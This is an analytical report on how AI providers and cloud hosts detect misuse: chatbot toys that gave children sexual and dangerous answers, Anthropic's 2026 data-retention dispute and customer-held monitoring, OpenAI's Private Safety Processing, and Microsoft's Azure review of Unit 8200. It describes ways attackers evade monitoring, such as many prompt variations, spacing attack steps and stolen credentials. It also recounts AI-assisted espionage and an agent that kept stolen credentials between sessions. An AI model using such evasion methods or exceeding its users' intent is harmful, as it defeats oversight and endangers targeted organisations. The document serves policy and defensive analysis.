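In December 2025, PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The article also reports that OpenAI was investigating whether another toymaker, Alilo, used its API. OpenAI evidently could not determine this immediately by checking a list of customers that make toys.

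Other toys still had serious faults. Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, tested three in January 2026 and judged 27% of their answers unsuitable for children (*AI Risk Assessment*, 2026). PIRG tested seven toys for its next annual report, and two of them, Alilo's bunny and a panda from GoLabs, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026). As with Kumma, their filters became less reliable in longer conversations. Both groups tested the toys as sold, and their results don't establish which company's model produced the answers.

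For its March 2026 report, PIRG also tested how easily a new toymaker could get access by signing up as a developer with several AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the group intended to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then made a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys described as running on them.

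OpenAI's current rules took effect on 20 November 2026. They prohibit exposing minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content, and sexual or violent role-play with minors. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the changes for children as clarifications. OpenAI already banned age-inappropriate content when PIRG tested Kumma, but it had not detected the violation.

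The rules also forbid "unsolicited safety testing". PIRG's original test used toys bought from shops, but its simulated bear might fall under this ban, depending on how OpenAI interprets the rule. Discouraging such tests would make it harder for OpenAI to find out about problems like Kumma's behaviour, which it learned of from outsiders.

OpenAI still requires advance approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for companies that give others direct access to its models. Reviewing those companies could help prevent a suspended customer from returning through a reseller. OpenAI's *Changelog* also describes separate approval for specialised cybersecurity models. A toymaker does not need approval just because its product uses an OpenAI model.

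### Whether approval would have stopped Kumma

The 2020 review might have missed Kumma's worst answers. It required a video of up to two minutes per feature, and in brief exchanges Kumma usually tried to change the subject. The explicit conversations took much longer. A reviewer who watched the video and read FoloToy's list of safeguards could reasonably have approved the bear.

However, the form's simplest questions would have been more useful than its video. A toy that talks freely with young children is open-ended and has vulnerable users, and FoloToy would have had to disclose both facts or lie. OpenAI could then have required an hour-long test and stricter filters, and watched the account more closely. In this case, the answers given at approval would have made monitoring more effective, even though approval and monitoring are often presented as alternatives.

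Cost is a good argument against reviewing every application on a service with a vast number of developers, but a weaker one against reviewing only toys. Murray and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China. If each submitted one toy and a tester spent a full day on it, the testing would take about seven people a full year. New versions would add to that, but a company of OpenAI's size could afford it.

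Refusals would still be contentious. PIRG's researchers noted that parents disagree about whether a toy should discuss religion or death with a child, and a reviewer with broad discretion could end up deciding for all of them. OpenAI could reduce this problem by judging toys only on narrower tests published in advance, such as whether a toy gives sexual answers or instructions for using dangerous objects.

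Like an app developer, a toymaker can change its product after approval, by rewriting its instructions or switching models overnight. OpenAI is better placed than an app store to notice new instructions, because they pass through its servers, but it sees nothing once the toy switches to another supplier's model. *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) warns parents that a bear bought in November may behave differently by February.

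A shop can inspect an AI toy and stop selling it even when the model's supplier is unknown. In December 2026, Amazon began removing many AI toys and introduced stricter checks for new ones (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*). Shops can also stop selling toys like the plush one the BBC tested that autumn, whose maker nobody could identify (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). But for toys already sold, someone still has to change or cut off the model, and that may be a company that does not know it is supplying a toy.

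## Who keeps the records: the 2026 dispute over Claude's data retention

A provider needs records of past requests to search them for suspicious customers. Until June 2026, approved customers could use Anthropic's Claude models under zero data retention, which meant Anthropic kept none of their prompts or answers. That month Anthropic released two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required 30-day data retention for everyone who used them. Banks and other regulated businesses objected. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced systems that search for misuse across many requests but leave the records with the customer.

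### Misuse that no single request reveals

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network engineer might ask any of these questions, but together they may point to a planned break-in.

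The likelihood ratio, introduced earlier for single requests, shows how much the combination adds. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are ten times as likely as other users to ask each of four kinds of question. If the four are independent, their ratios multiply.

| Kinds of question seen from one account (invented example) | Combined likelihood ratio | Share of such accounts that belong to attackers |
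|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 0.1% |
| Two | 100 | 1% |
| Three | 1,000 | 9% |
| Four | 10,000 | 50% |

The example makes the method look more effective than it would be in practice. A professional security tester asks all four kinds of question, so real clues overlap and the ratio rises more slowly. But a system that keeps no record of earlier conversations can't get past the first row.

Repeated requests can be as revealing as combinations of different ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a technique of sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. A check that examines each request separately might refuse 297 of them without detecting that they all came from one person.

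Under zero data retention, a provider can still check an entire conversation if the customer's software resends it with each new message. The provider could also count refusals for each account without keeping any text. The companies disagree about how much of the original text is needed for detection across sessions, and who should hold it.

Anthropic's best-known case dates from mid-September 2025, when it noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic reported that November that the individual tasks had looked harmless, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. During a ten-day investigation, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought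 this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

A more recent operation had a similar pattern. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated work to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Both accounts come from Anthropic and describe only campaigns that it caught. They are good evidence that investigators need to see many requests together, but weaker evidence for ending zero data retention. Anthropic did not say that the 2025 operators had used zero-retention accounts, and it evidently had enough records to reconstruct what they did.

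### Thirty days on every platform

Anthropic applies the retention rule to what it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities go substantially beyond those of earlier models and create elevated risk if misused. The company designated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, version 5.1 of each on 31 August and version 5.2 of each on 9 November. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

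The standard policy has four steps:

1. The company holding the records stores every prompt and answer for at least 30 days.
2. Automated systems examine the records for signs of misuse, including patterns across many requests.
3. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can read it. A log that reviewers cannot alter records every time they do.
4. Software deletes the records after 30 days, unless the systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them.

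The policy did not affect older models or people with personal Claude accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. A bank with zero data retention, for example, could keep using Claude Opus 4.8, but it had to accept retention in any workspace where it wanted to use Fable 5.

Under the time limit, an investigator who starts on the day of an alert can look back only 30 days. If the investigation takes ten days, as the one in 2025 did, the oldest third of that material will have expired by the end unless the systems flagged it. If an attacker waits more than a month between steps, investigators may also be unable to compare them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" without showing that 30 days was the right one.

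### What the rule changed on Amazon's cloud

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud company they already use, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells models from several makers through a service called Bedrock. For every Claude model before Fable 5, prompts and answers on Bedrock stayed within AWS, and Anthropic never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*.

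This arrangement made it easier for customers' lawyers and security teams to approve Bedrock, but it left Anthropic unable to investigate misuse. AWS did not necessarily have the records either. Its documentation gives Opus 4.8 as an example of a model for which it keeps no prompts or answers, whatever setting the customer chooses.

Bedrock customers can set data retention for their whole account in a region or for a single project. AWS's *Data retention* lists the options in order, from keeping nothing to sharing content with the model's maker. Each model has a minimum setting, and Bedrock rejects requests to that model from customers whose setting is lower.

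In June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked only with the most permissive setting, "provider_data_share". A customer who selected it agreed to send prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and might have people review them. AWS warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

InfoQ was especially critical of the launch because the setting became available in the same minute as the models, without advance notice to customers' security teams. AWS had provided a way to forbid data sharing across a whole organisation, but explained it only in a subsection of its documentation. Changes to the setting also appeared under a different label in customers' activity logs, so existing alarms for Bedrock would miss them. A developer with the right permissions could therefore have agreed to share data before the security team knew this was possible.

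Few customers can have sent much data this way, because AWS withdrew both models on 12 June at Anthropic's request, after a US export-control directive.

AWS has since changed the arrangement. According to its documentation for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the setting that shared customers' data with Anthropic is now "legacy" and no longer does so. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but customers must now let AWS staff do it and let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Cloud companies usually promise customers more privacy than this. Microsoft, for example, has a rule against reading customer content.

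Under the standard policy, the holder of the records now depends on where the customer buys the model.

| Where the customer gets Claude | Who holds the 30 days of records |
|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, although the customer buys through AWS |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Google |

For Microsoft's service, Foundry, Anthropic says that customers set retention for each subscription, but it does not specify where the records go.

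This division satisfies customers who trust their cloud company more than Anthropic, but it weakens one of the arguments for keeping records. An attacker could hold accounts with Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic, and if each company searches only its own records, none of them sees the whole campaign. The companies could address this by exchanging warnings, but a warning without the text would be harder to match with activity elsewhere.

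### The objections of regulated customers

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's value was its neutral position between customers and model makers. Without that neutrality, he wrote in a critique quoted by InfoQ, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

Some objections concerned contracts. Under the June arrangement, Anthropic became another company handling the customer's data. A regulated business would have to amend its agreements, update its list of such companies and reconsider its legal basis for each use of the model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that businesses may have to notify all their own customers when they add such a company.

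Customers also objected to who might read the data. Many banks, law firms and drug companies must follow rules on who may see privileged legal material, market-moving information or drug safety reports. Their own staff have the necessary training and clearance, but Anthropic's reviewers are outsiders. According to Help Net Security, these customers accepted the need for review but did not want Anthropic to do it.

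The evidence from hospitals and European companies is thinner. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter with health data whose employer had signed the privacy contract required by US health law with AWS, but not with Anthropic. A German commenter called the rule a deal breaker. Both comments are anonymous, but the legal problems they describe are real. Farris also warned European customers that US authorities could demand data held by Anthropic, an American company. Amazon is American too, so customers already faced this risk before the June rule exposed them to a second company under US law.

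### Anthropic's reply: stolen credentials

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. But it considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests.

Anthropic's reason for monitoring even legitimate businesses, such as banks, is that attackers sometimes use their credentials. A credential such as an API key identifies the account that sends a request, but does not prove that the sender has any right to use it. Each request made with a stolen key can look ordinary. The theft becomes apparent only when someone compares the requests with the customer's usual behaviour. They might arrive at odd hours, for example, or concern subjects the bank never deals with.

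This is the best argument for monitoring trusted customers, because it holds even if they have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says it has seen such cases but doesn't say how many, so it is hard to judge how much of the total risk they account for.

Anthropic also made exceptions to the rule before its replacement was ready. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which the customer keeps the records. Until that system became available, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, and Anthropic later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. The system entered public beta in late November. For about twelve weeks, therefore, some customers, presumably including large companies whose credentials are worth stealing, could use these models without stored text that anyone could search for long-running attacks.

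The compromise suggests that Anthropic considered the added risk tolerable for a limited time, at least for customers it had approved. It does not show that retention is useless, because Anthropic could still check each request as it arrived and had decided which organisations were eligible.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pressure from businesses. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default for Covered Models and only eligible organisations can avoid it. OpenAI had previewed its rival system 13 days before Anthropic's announcement, which may have added to the pressure. But Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, and according to Help Net Security a group representing large banks had worked with the company for months, so the design cannot have been only a response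 to OpenAI.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system saves the customer's prompts and Claude's answers in the customer's own cloud storage. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and logs who opens the records. Once the text is in this storage, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.

Automated software then searches a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. According to Pogorelec, it can also detect AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. Anthropic has not said how long the window is, so customers can't tell how far apart an attacker would need to space the steps of an attack to avoid detection.

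When the software finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the case from storage or through an API, and can feed it into its existing software for tracking security alerts. To investigate, the team opens the original conversations in its own records, which nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read.

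Customers can adopt the storage, the encryption keys and the fully automated review separately. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers must pay their cloud company to store and move the data, and pay people to examine the alerts. The large banks that helped design the system already have teams for this, but a small hospital might have nobody free to read the alerts.

On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and all the data stays within its systems. Anthropic designed the scheme but does not run the monitoring there.

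### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system also searches related requests for patterns without letting OpenAI's staff read them. It differs mainly in that an alert gives OpenAI the category and severity of the suspected activity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it in its own systems. If the customer disputes OpenAI's decision, it can share the relevant conversations.

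OpenAI's documentation on data controls describes two ways to store the text. Customers who want to keep zero data retention must provide storage they control and meet further technical requirements. In the other mode, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted form.

In its August preview of the second mode, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys and that its staff would have no copy. The later documentation says that people at OpenAI will not review the text "unless required by applicable law". If only the customer can decrypt the text, it is unclear how they could review it even under a legal order. The documentation on data controls does not say who holds the keys, though OpenAI's technical white paper has an appendix on this mode.

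| | Standard 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud account | In storage the customer controls, or with OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can use their own | The customer | The customer, according to the August preview |
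| What the analysis reports | Flagged conversations | A Safety Case without prompts or answers | Category and severity to OpenAI, a full alert to the customer |
| Who reviews an alert | Approved staff at Anthropic; on Bedrock, AWS staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI decides on enforcement from the signal |

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic's original rule was meant to give it enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI's system was meant to let the customer hold the case and the provider hold the alert. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI in leaving records with the customer. Its announcement describes alerts going to the customer and does not mention a copy for Anthropic.

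### What customer-held keys protect

Software cannot search for patterns in text it cannot decrypt. Under Anthropic's general scheme for customer-managed keys, the customer creates a key in its cloud account and lets Anthropic use it. The cloud company logs each use, so the customer can see when Anthropic's systems have used the key. Those systems can read the text while they are using the key.

Customers therefore have to trust that only the monitoring software reads the text, and that it reports no more than the provider has promised. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes backing such promises with technical evidence. One method is remote attestation, in which a computer proves to an outsider which software it is running. Combined with confidential computing, it could give customers evidence they can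 check instead of a written policy. Tetali lists remaining difficulties, including appeals, security incidents and software updates. Updates are a problem because a proof about one version of the software does not apply to the next.

Monitoring requests through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing is easier than monitoring customers who rent hardware to run their own models, because the model's provider or its cloud partner already handles every request. The hard part is retaining the requests without letting staff read them.

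### What was in use by December 2026

Anthropic had put Enterprise Frontier Safeguards into use with its first customers by 24 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). The public beta covered customers who bought Claude directly from Anthropic, through either of the AWS services or through Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. Customers could store records with Amazon or Google, but Pogorelec did not yet list Microsoft's storage, which Anthropic had promised in September. Eligible organisations had to wait for instructions before they could start.

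Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program by proving their identity and describing their work. On Bedrock, Anthropic already accepts applications only from customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

The state of OpenAI's system is less clear. In August, early customers were testing it, and OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout and publish the white paper in September. Documentation revised after 24 September lists Private Safety Processing among its data controls and refers customers to the white paper and a setup guide. So OpenAI had moved beyond the preview by the autumn, but the documentation does not give the number of customers using it.

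OpenAI offers Private Retention for only three of its API services: the two main ones for generating text and a newer one called Decisions. Image generation and OpenAI's hosted agents are among the excluded services. Paid consumer versions of ChatGPT are also excluded, since zero data retention never applied to them.

### When the customer is the offender

If a thief has stolen a bank's key, the bank wants to know and can cancel the key within minutes. The same is true if an employee is breaking the rules or an agent has exceeded its instructions. In each case, the customer has good reason to act on an alert and knows better than the provider what normal activity looks like.

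A customer has mixed motives when its own product causes the problem. FoloToy, which makes the talking bear, would have had to choose between ignoring an alert and withdrawing its main product. Anthropic has partly avoided this problem by limiting its temporary zero-retention offer to businesses' internal applications. Makers of certain products can extend the option to their own business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic, which is working to include more products. Each extension puts another company between Anthropic and the people using the model.

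The hardest case is a customer that is itself carrying out an attack. An alert sent only to that customer would reveal which activity the software had flagged. The attacker could then slow down or move the work to another account. It might also delete the stored records, unless the provider treated missing records as grounds for suspension.

OpenAI's design handles this case better, because OpenAI receives its own signal and can suspend the account without asking the customer. Anthropic's announcement leaves open whether Anthropic would hear about the alert. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, where the data stays with the cloud company, Anthropic might hear only if the customer or the cloud company told it.

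However, acting on only a category and a severity level can harm honest customers. A serious cyber warning might come from a break-in or from a bank's authorised test of its own defences, and OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversations to find out which. If OpenAI suspends the account, the customer must either reveal the text or accept the suspension, and some customers, such as law firms, may not be free to reveal it. This could happen often, because most alerts can be false even when a classifier is accurate, as the earlier example of rare misuse showed.

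Neither company said in its announcement whether its software can compare one customer's records with another's. If the software examines each customer separately, it will find patterns across one organisation's sessions but could miss a campaign spread across several organisations' stolen accounts, because each account might show only a small part of it.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring in general. It rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models after training. For fifteen of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology. But those ratings assume that the organisation running the service cooperates and that the user has low or medium capability. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the service itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and a second person who rated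 seven of the mechanisms gave exactly the same rating for five, so they are better read as an informed assessment than as a measurement.

### The powers each company keeps

Both companies can still act when they do not hold the records. Under Anthropic's terms for temporary zero data retention, its usage rules, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic. A real-time classifier checks a request while the model is handling it, so it can stop a plainly forbidden request from any customer. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the zero-retention arrangement, including in response to misuse.

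OpenAI reserves the right to deny particular customers zero data retention on particular models. It can then move them to Private Retention or, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, to Safety Retention, in which it keeps conversations that its classifiers flag and lets staff read them. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings, because US law requires it to report apparent abuse material.

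OpenAI notifies customers in writing before it applies either retention mode. Honest customers need that notice to meet their own legal duties, but it also gives dishonest ones time to stop. Withdrawing zero data retention creates records only from that day on. To find out what happened earlier, the provider would need the customer's cooperation, or investigators would need a legal order for the customer's storage. The espionage investigation of 2025 would have been much harder if the operators had held the only copy of their conversations.

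### No published detection rates

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a detection rate in its announcement of these systems or its documentation on data retention, so customers cannot tell what share of long-running attacks either system would find, how many false alarms to expect, or whether monitoring customer-held records works as well as the 30-day rule did. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for the 30-day rule either. Gogia considers the designs feasible because security companies have long relied on signals derived from data, but thinks the hard part is verifying that the systems work.

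A useful test would resemble the one Cheng and colleagues ran on voice apps. A team would stage harmless imitation attacks, some within one account and others spread across several customers. It would test them under three arrangements: checks on single requests, 30 days of records held by the provider, and records held by customers. Comparing the first two would show how much retention adds to detection. Comparing the last two would show whether anything is lost when the provider's staff can no longer read the text. The team would also have to run ordinary traffic through all three to count false alarms.

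The providers could do this themselves, and large customers could do part of it. Banks already hire specialists to attack their systems, and could ask them to misuse a Claude account and see whether a Safety Case appears. The banks would need the provider's permission, since a realistic simulated attack could get the account suspended.

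## Microsoft Azure and Unit 8200: a host that does not read its customers' data

Under the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026, software still searches the records that customers keep. Microsoft promises its Azure cloud customers more privacy, and does not open their files when it investigates a suspected breach of its rules. In 2025 it investigated Israel's defence ministry under this restriction, after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was using Azure to store the phone calls of millions of Palestinians.

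### What the ministry bought

Through Azure, Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI services such as transcription, translation and OpenAI's models. Azure is a very general platform, since customers can store any kind of file and run their own software. According to Microsoft (2025), Israel's Ministry of Defense was an ordinary commercial customer on standard terms. Those terms prohibit using Azure for mass surveillance of civilians.

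Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, comparable to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, reports that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in November 2021 and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions of people, and Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Microsoft says that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

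Microsoft knew more about one smaller project. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave Israel emergency help in rescuing hostages, approving some requests and denying others. Azure's ordinary customers do not have to explain each use in this way.

### From the first reports to the cut-off

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), published in February 2025, reported figures from inside Microsoft. By March 2024, the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the attack. By July 2024, the data it stored with Microsoft had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, including phone calls, which it could compare with its own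 targeting systems. The report made the central allegation public seven months before Microsoft cut off any services.

Microsoft responded on 15 May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. It said it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and hired an outside firm. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported that in the statement Microsoft acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war.

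Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Says There’s ‘No Evidence’* pointed out that the company therefore couldn't know the full extent of the use. But the review was also weak on Azure itself, where Microsoft held the data. It relied on interviews and documents, and a search that doesn't open the stored files could easily miss a store of intercepted calls, so its failure to find evidence is only weak evidence that no misuse occurred.

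The joint investigation, which includes The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* (2025), appeared on 6 August. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the stored calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the calls were often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Microsoft told The Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*.

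The Israeli military said it worked with companies to counter terrorism, under legally supervised agreements and in line with international law. After publication, it added that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, 50 days after the investigation appeared, Smith, the company's president, wrote to employees that Microsoft had disabled a set of services used by a unit within the ministry. In that message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he wrote that the evidence supports "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, but he did not name the unit or state that it had broken Microsoft's terms. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* (2025) reproduces the Guardian's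 report that Microsoft privately told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated its terms by storing the surveillance data in Azure.

### What business records can show

The second review used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft, Covington and the technical consultants did not open the ministry's files. According to Smith, the review found that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and had also used AI services.

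| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bills | Which account stored how much, and in which country | Whether the files are phone calls, drone footage or payrolls |
| Bills for AI services | Which services the account used, and how heavily | Whose words the software processed, and how the customer got them |
| Emails, messages and meeting notes | What employees knew or heard about the customer's plans | Whether the customer told them the truth, and what it did later |

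The volume of data is especially easy to misread. The leaked documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's Dutch servers in July 2025, which +972 Magazine equates to about 200 million hours of audio. That conversion assumes 128 kilobits per second, a common rate for music. At 64 kilobits, the traditional standard for telephone lines, the same space would hold 400 million hours. It could also hold a year of high-definition video from about 580 cameras, at five megabits per second. Dozens of Israeli army units bought services from Microsoft, and the Dutch figure does not separate Unit 8200's data from that of the other units.

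Emails and meeting notes could supply much of the information missing from the bills. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft's own leaked documents recorded that Unit 8200 intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. They also described daily contact between the unit and Microsoft's engineers. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the data was. But the unit had told them that its servers were full and the files were audio, and the source thought this made it obvious what the data was.

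Microsoft denies that it knew of any surveillance of civilians, and the account of what its Israeli executives heard comes from one anonymous person. But the company knew that its customer was a signals intelligence agency that wanted to store an enormous amount of data, which was reason enough to ask what the data was. So Microsoft's refusal to open customers' files only partly explains why it didn't notice the surveillance.

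Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access under its privacy commitments. Israeli officers could describe what the recordings contained and how the military used them, which billing records would not show.

Microsoft also gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. This is a practical way to act on incomplete evidence, because the customer can choose what to reveal and the host does not open any files. Microsoft does not say whether the ministry provided anything.

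### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including their cloud storage and AI services. A subscription is an account under which a customer buys a set of Azure services. Large customers have many, so Microsoft could cut off one activity without disrupting the ministry's other work. It continued to help protect Israel from cyberattacks, and many other agreements, such as licences for Windows and Office, remained in force. In its 2026 summary, Microsoft still lists language translation among the AI services it provides to the ministry.

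The narrow cutoff left the military with hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee group No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but noted that it covered only a small subset of services to one unit. An Israeli security official said the decision had not damaged the military's operational capabilities.

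Human rights groups also called on Microsoft to go further and suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies, in a letter described in Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the cut-off and urged Google and Amazon to do at least as much.

### Where the data went

The recordings were apparently gone before Microsoft acted. According to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review*, sources told the Guardian that the collection of calls, as much as 8,000 terabytes, seemed to have left the Netherlands within days of the August report. Intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military replied to questions about this.

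Other evidence gives more support to the claim that the data left Azure than to the claim about where it went. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that Israeli news outlets quoted military officials who said the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data beforehand. In December 2025 Microsoft said that the customer had stored the data with another provider, but it named neither the customer nor the provider.

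Campaigners have since accused Microsoft of helping with the move. That month, the Irish Data Protection Commission received a complaint based on internal screenshots from whistleblowers. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) reports the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' claims that Microsoft greatly increased the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data can enter or leave an account at one time, and that the transfer began on 7 August. Microsoft announced its review eight days later. If all 8,000 terabytes left in those eight days, the average was 1,000 terabytes a day.

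The council believes this shows that Microsoft controlled whether so much data could leave Europe so quickly. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports the allegation that the company helped remove evidence. Raising the quota could also be a routine service for a large customer, so the screenshots alone would not prove that anyone meant to hide anything.

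Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer had chosen to move it, and that the transfer "in no way impeded our investigation" (quoted in Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data*, 2025). The last claim is plausible, because Microsoft was never going to open the files and kept its own business records. But a European regulator might have been able to demand the files while they were in the Netherlands. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned of a similar risk in 2022, saying that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over stored data.

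If Microsoft had suspended the accounts on the day the investigation appeared, it would have locked a government out of its intelligence files based on a newspaper report. Waiting for evidence gave Unit 8200 time to move all its data elsewhere. Data is easier to move than a product built around one company's model, because a recording plays the same way on any server. FoloToy, the small company that makes the talking bear, also had other suppliers to turn to. But it lost access the day after a report, while Unit 8200 had seven weeks to prepare.

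A cut-off can therefore end Microsoft's part in the surveillance without ending the surveillance. It may also make any later misuse harder to discover, because the emails and meeting notes from the years on Azure are in Microsoft's files and a new host would not have them.

### What changed at Microsoft

In May 2026 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, and several managers responsible for governance were leaving after an internal investigation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarises the report. Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, and temporarily placed the subsidiary under Microsoft France. If local managers did withhold information, headquarters was missing facts that Microsoft's own employees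 knew.

Microsoft then published its final summary. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and the company announced work in five areas:

- closer review of national security contracts before signing
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic checks on whether a project or the political situation has changed
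- clearer guidance for employees on acceptable use
- a new channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously

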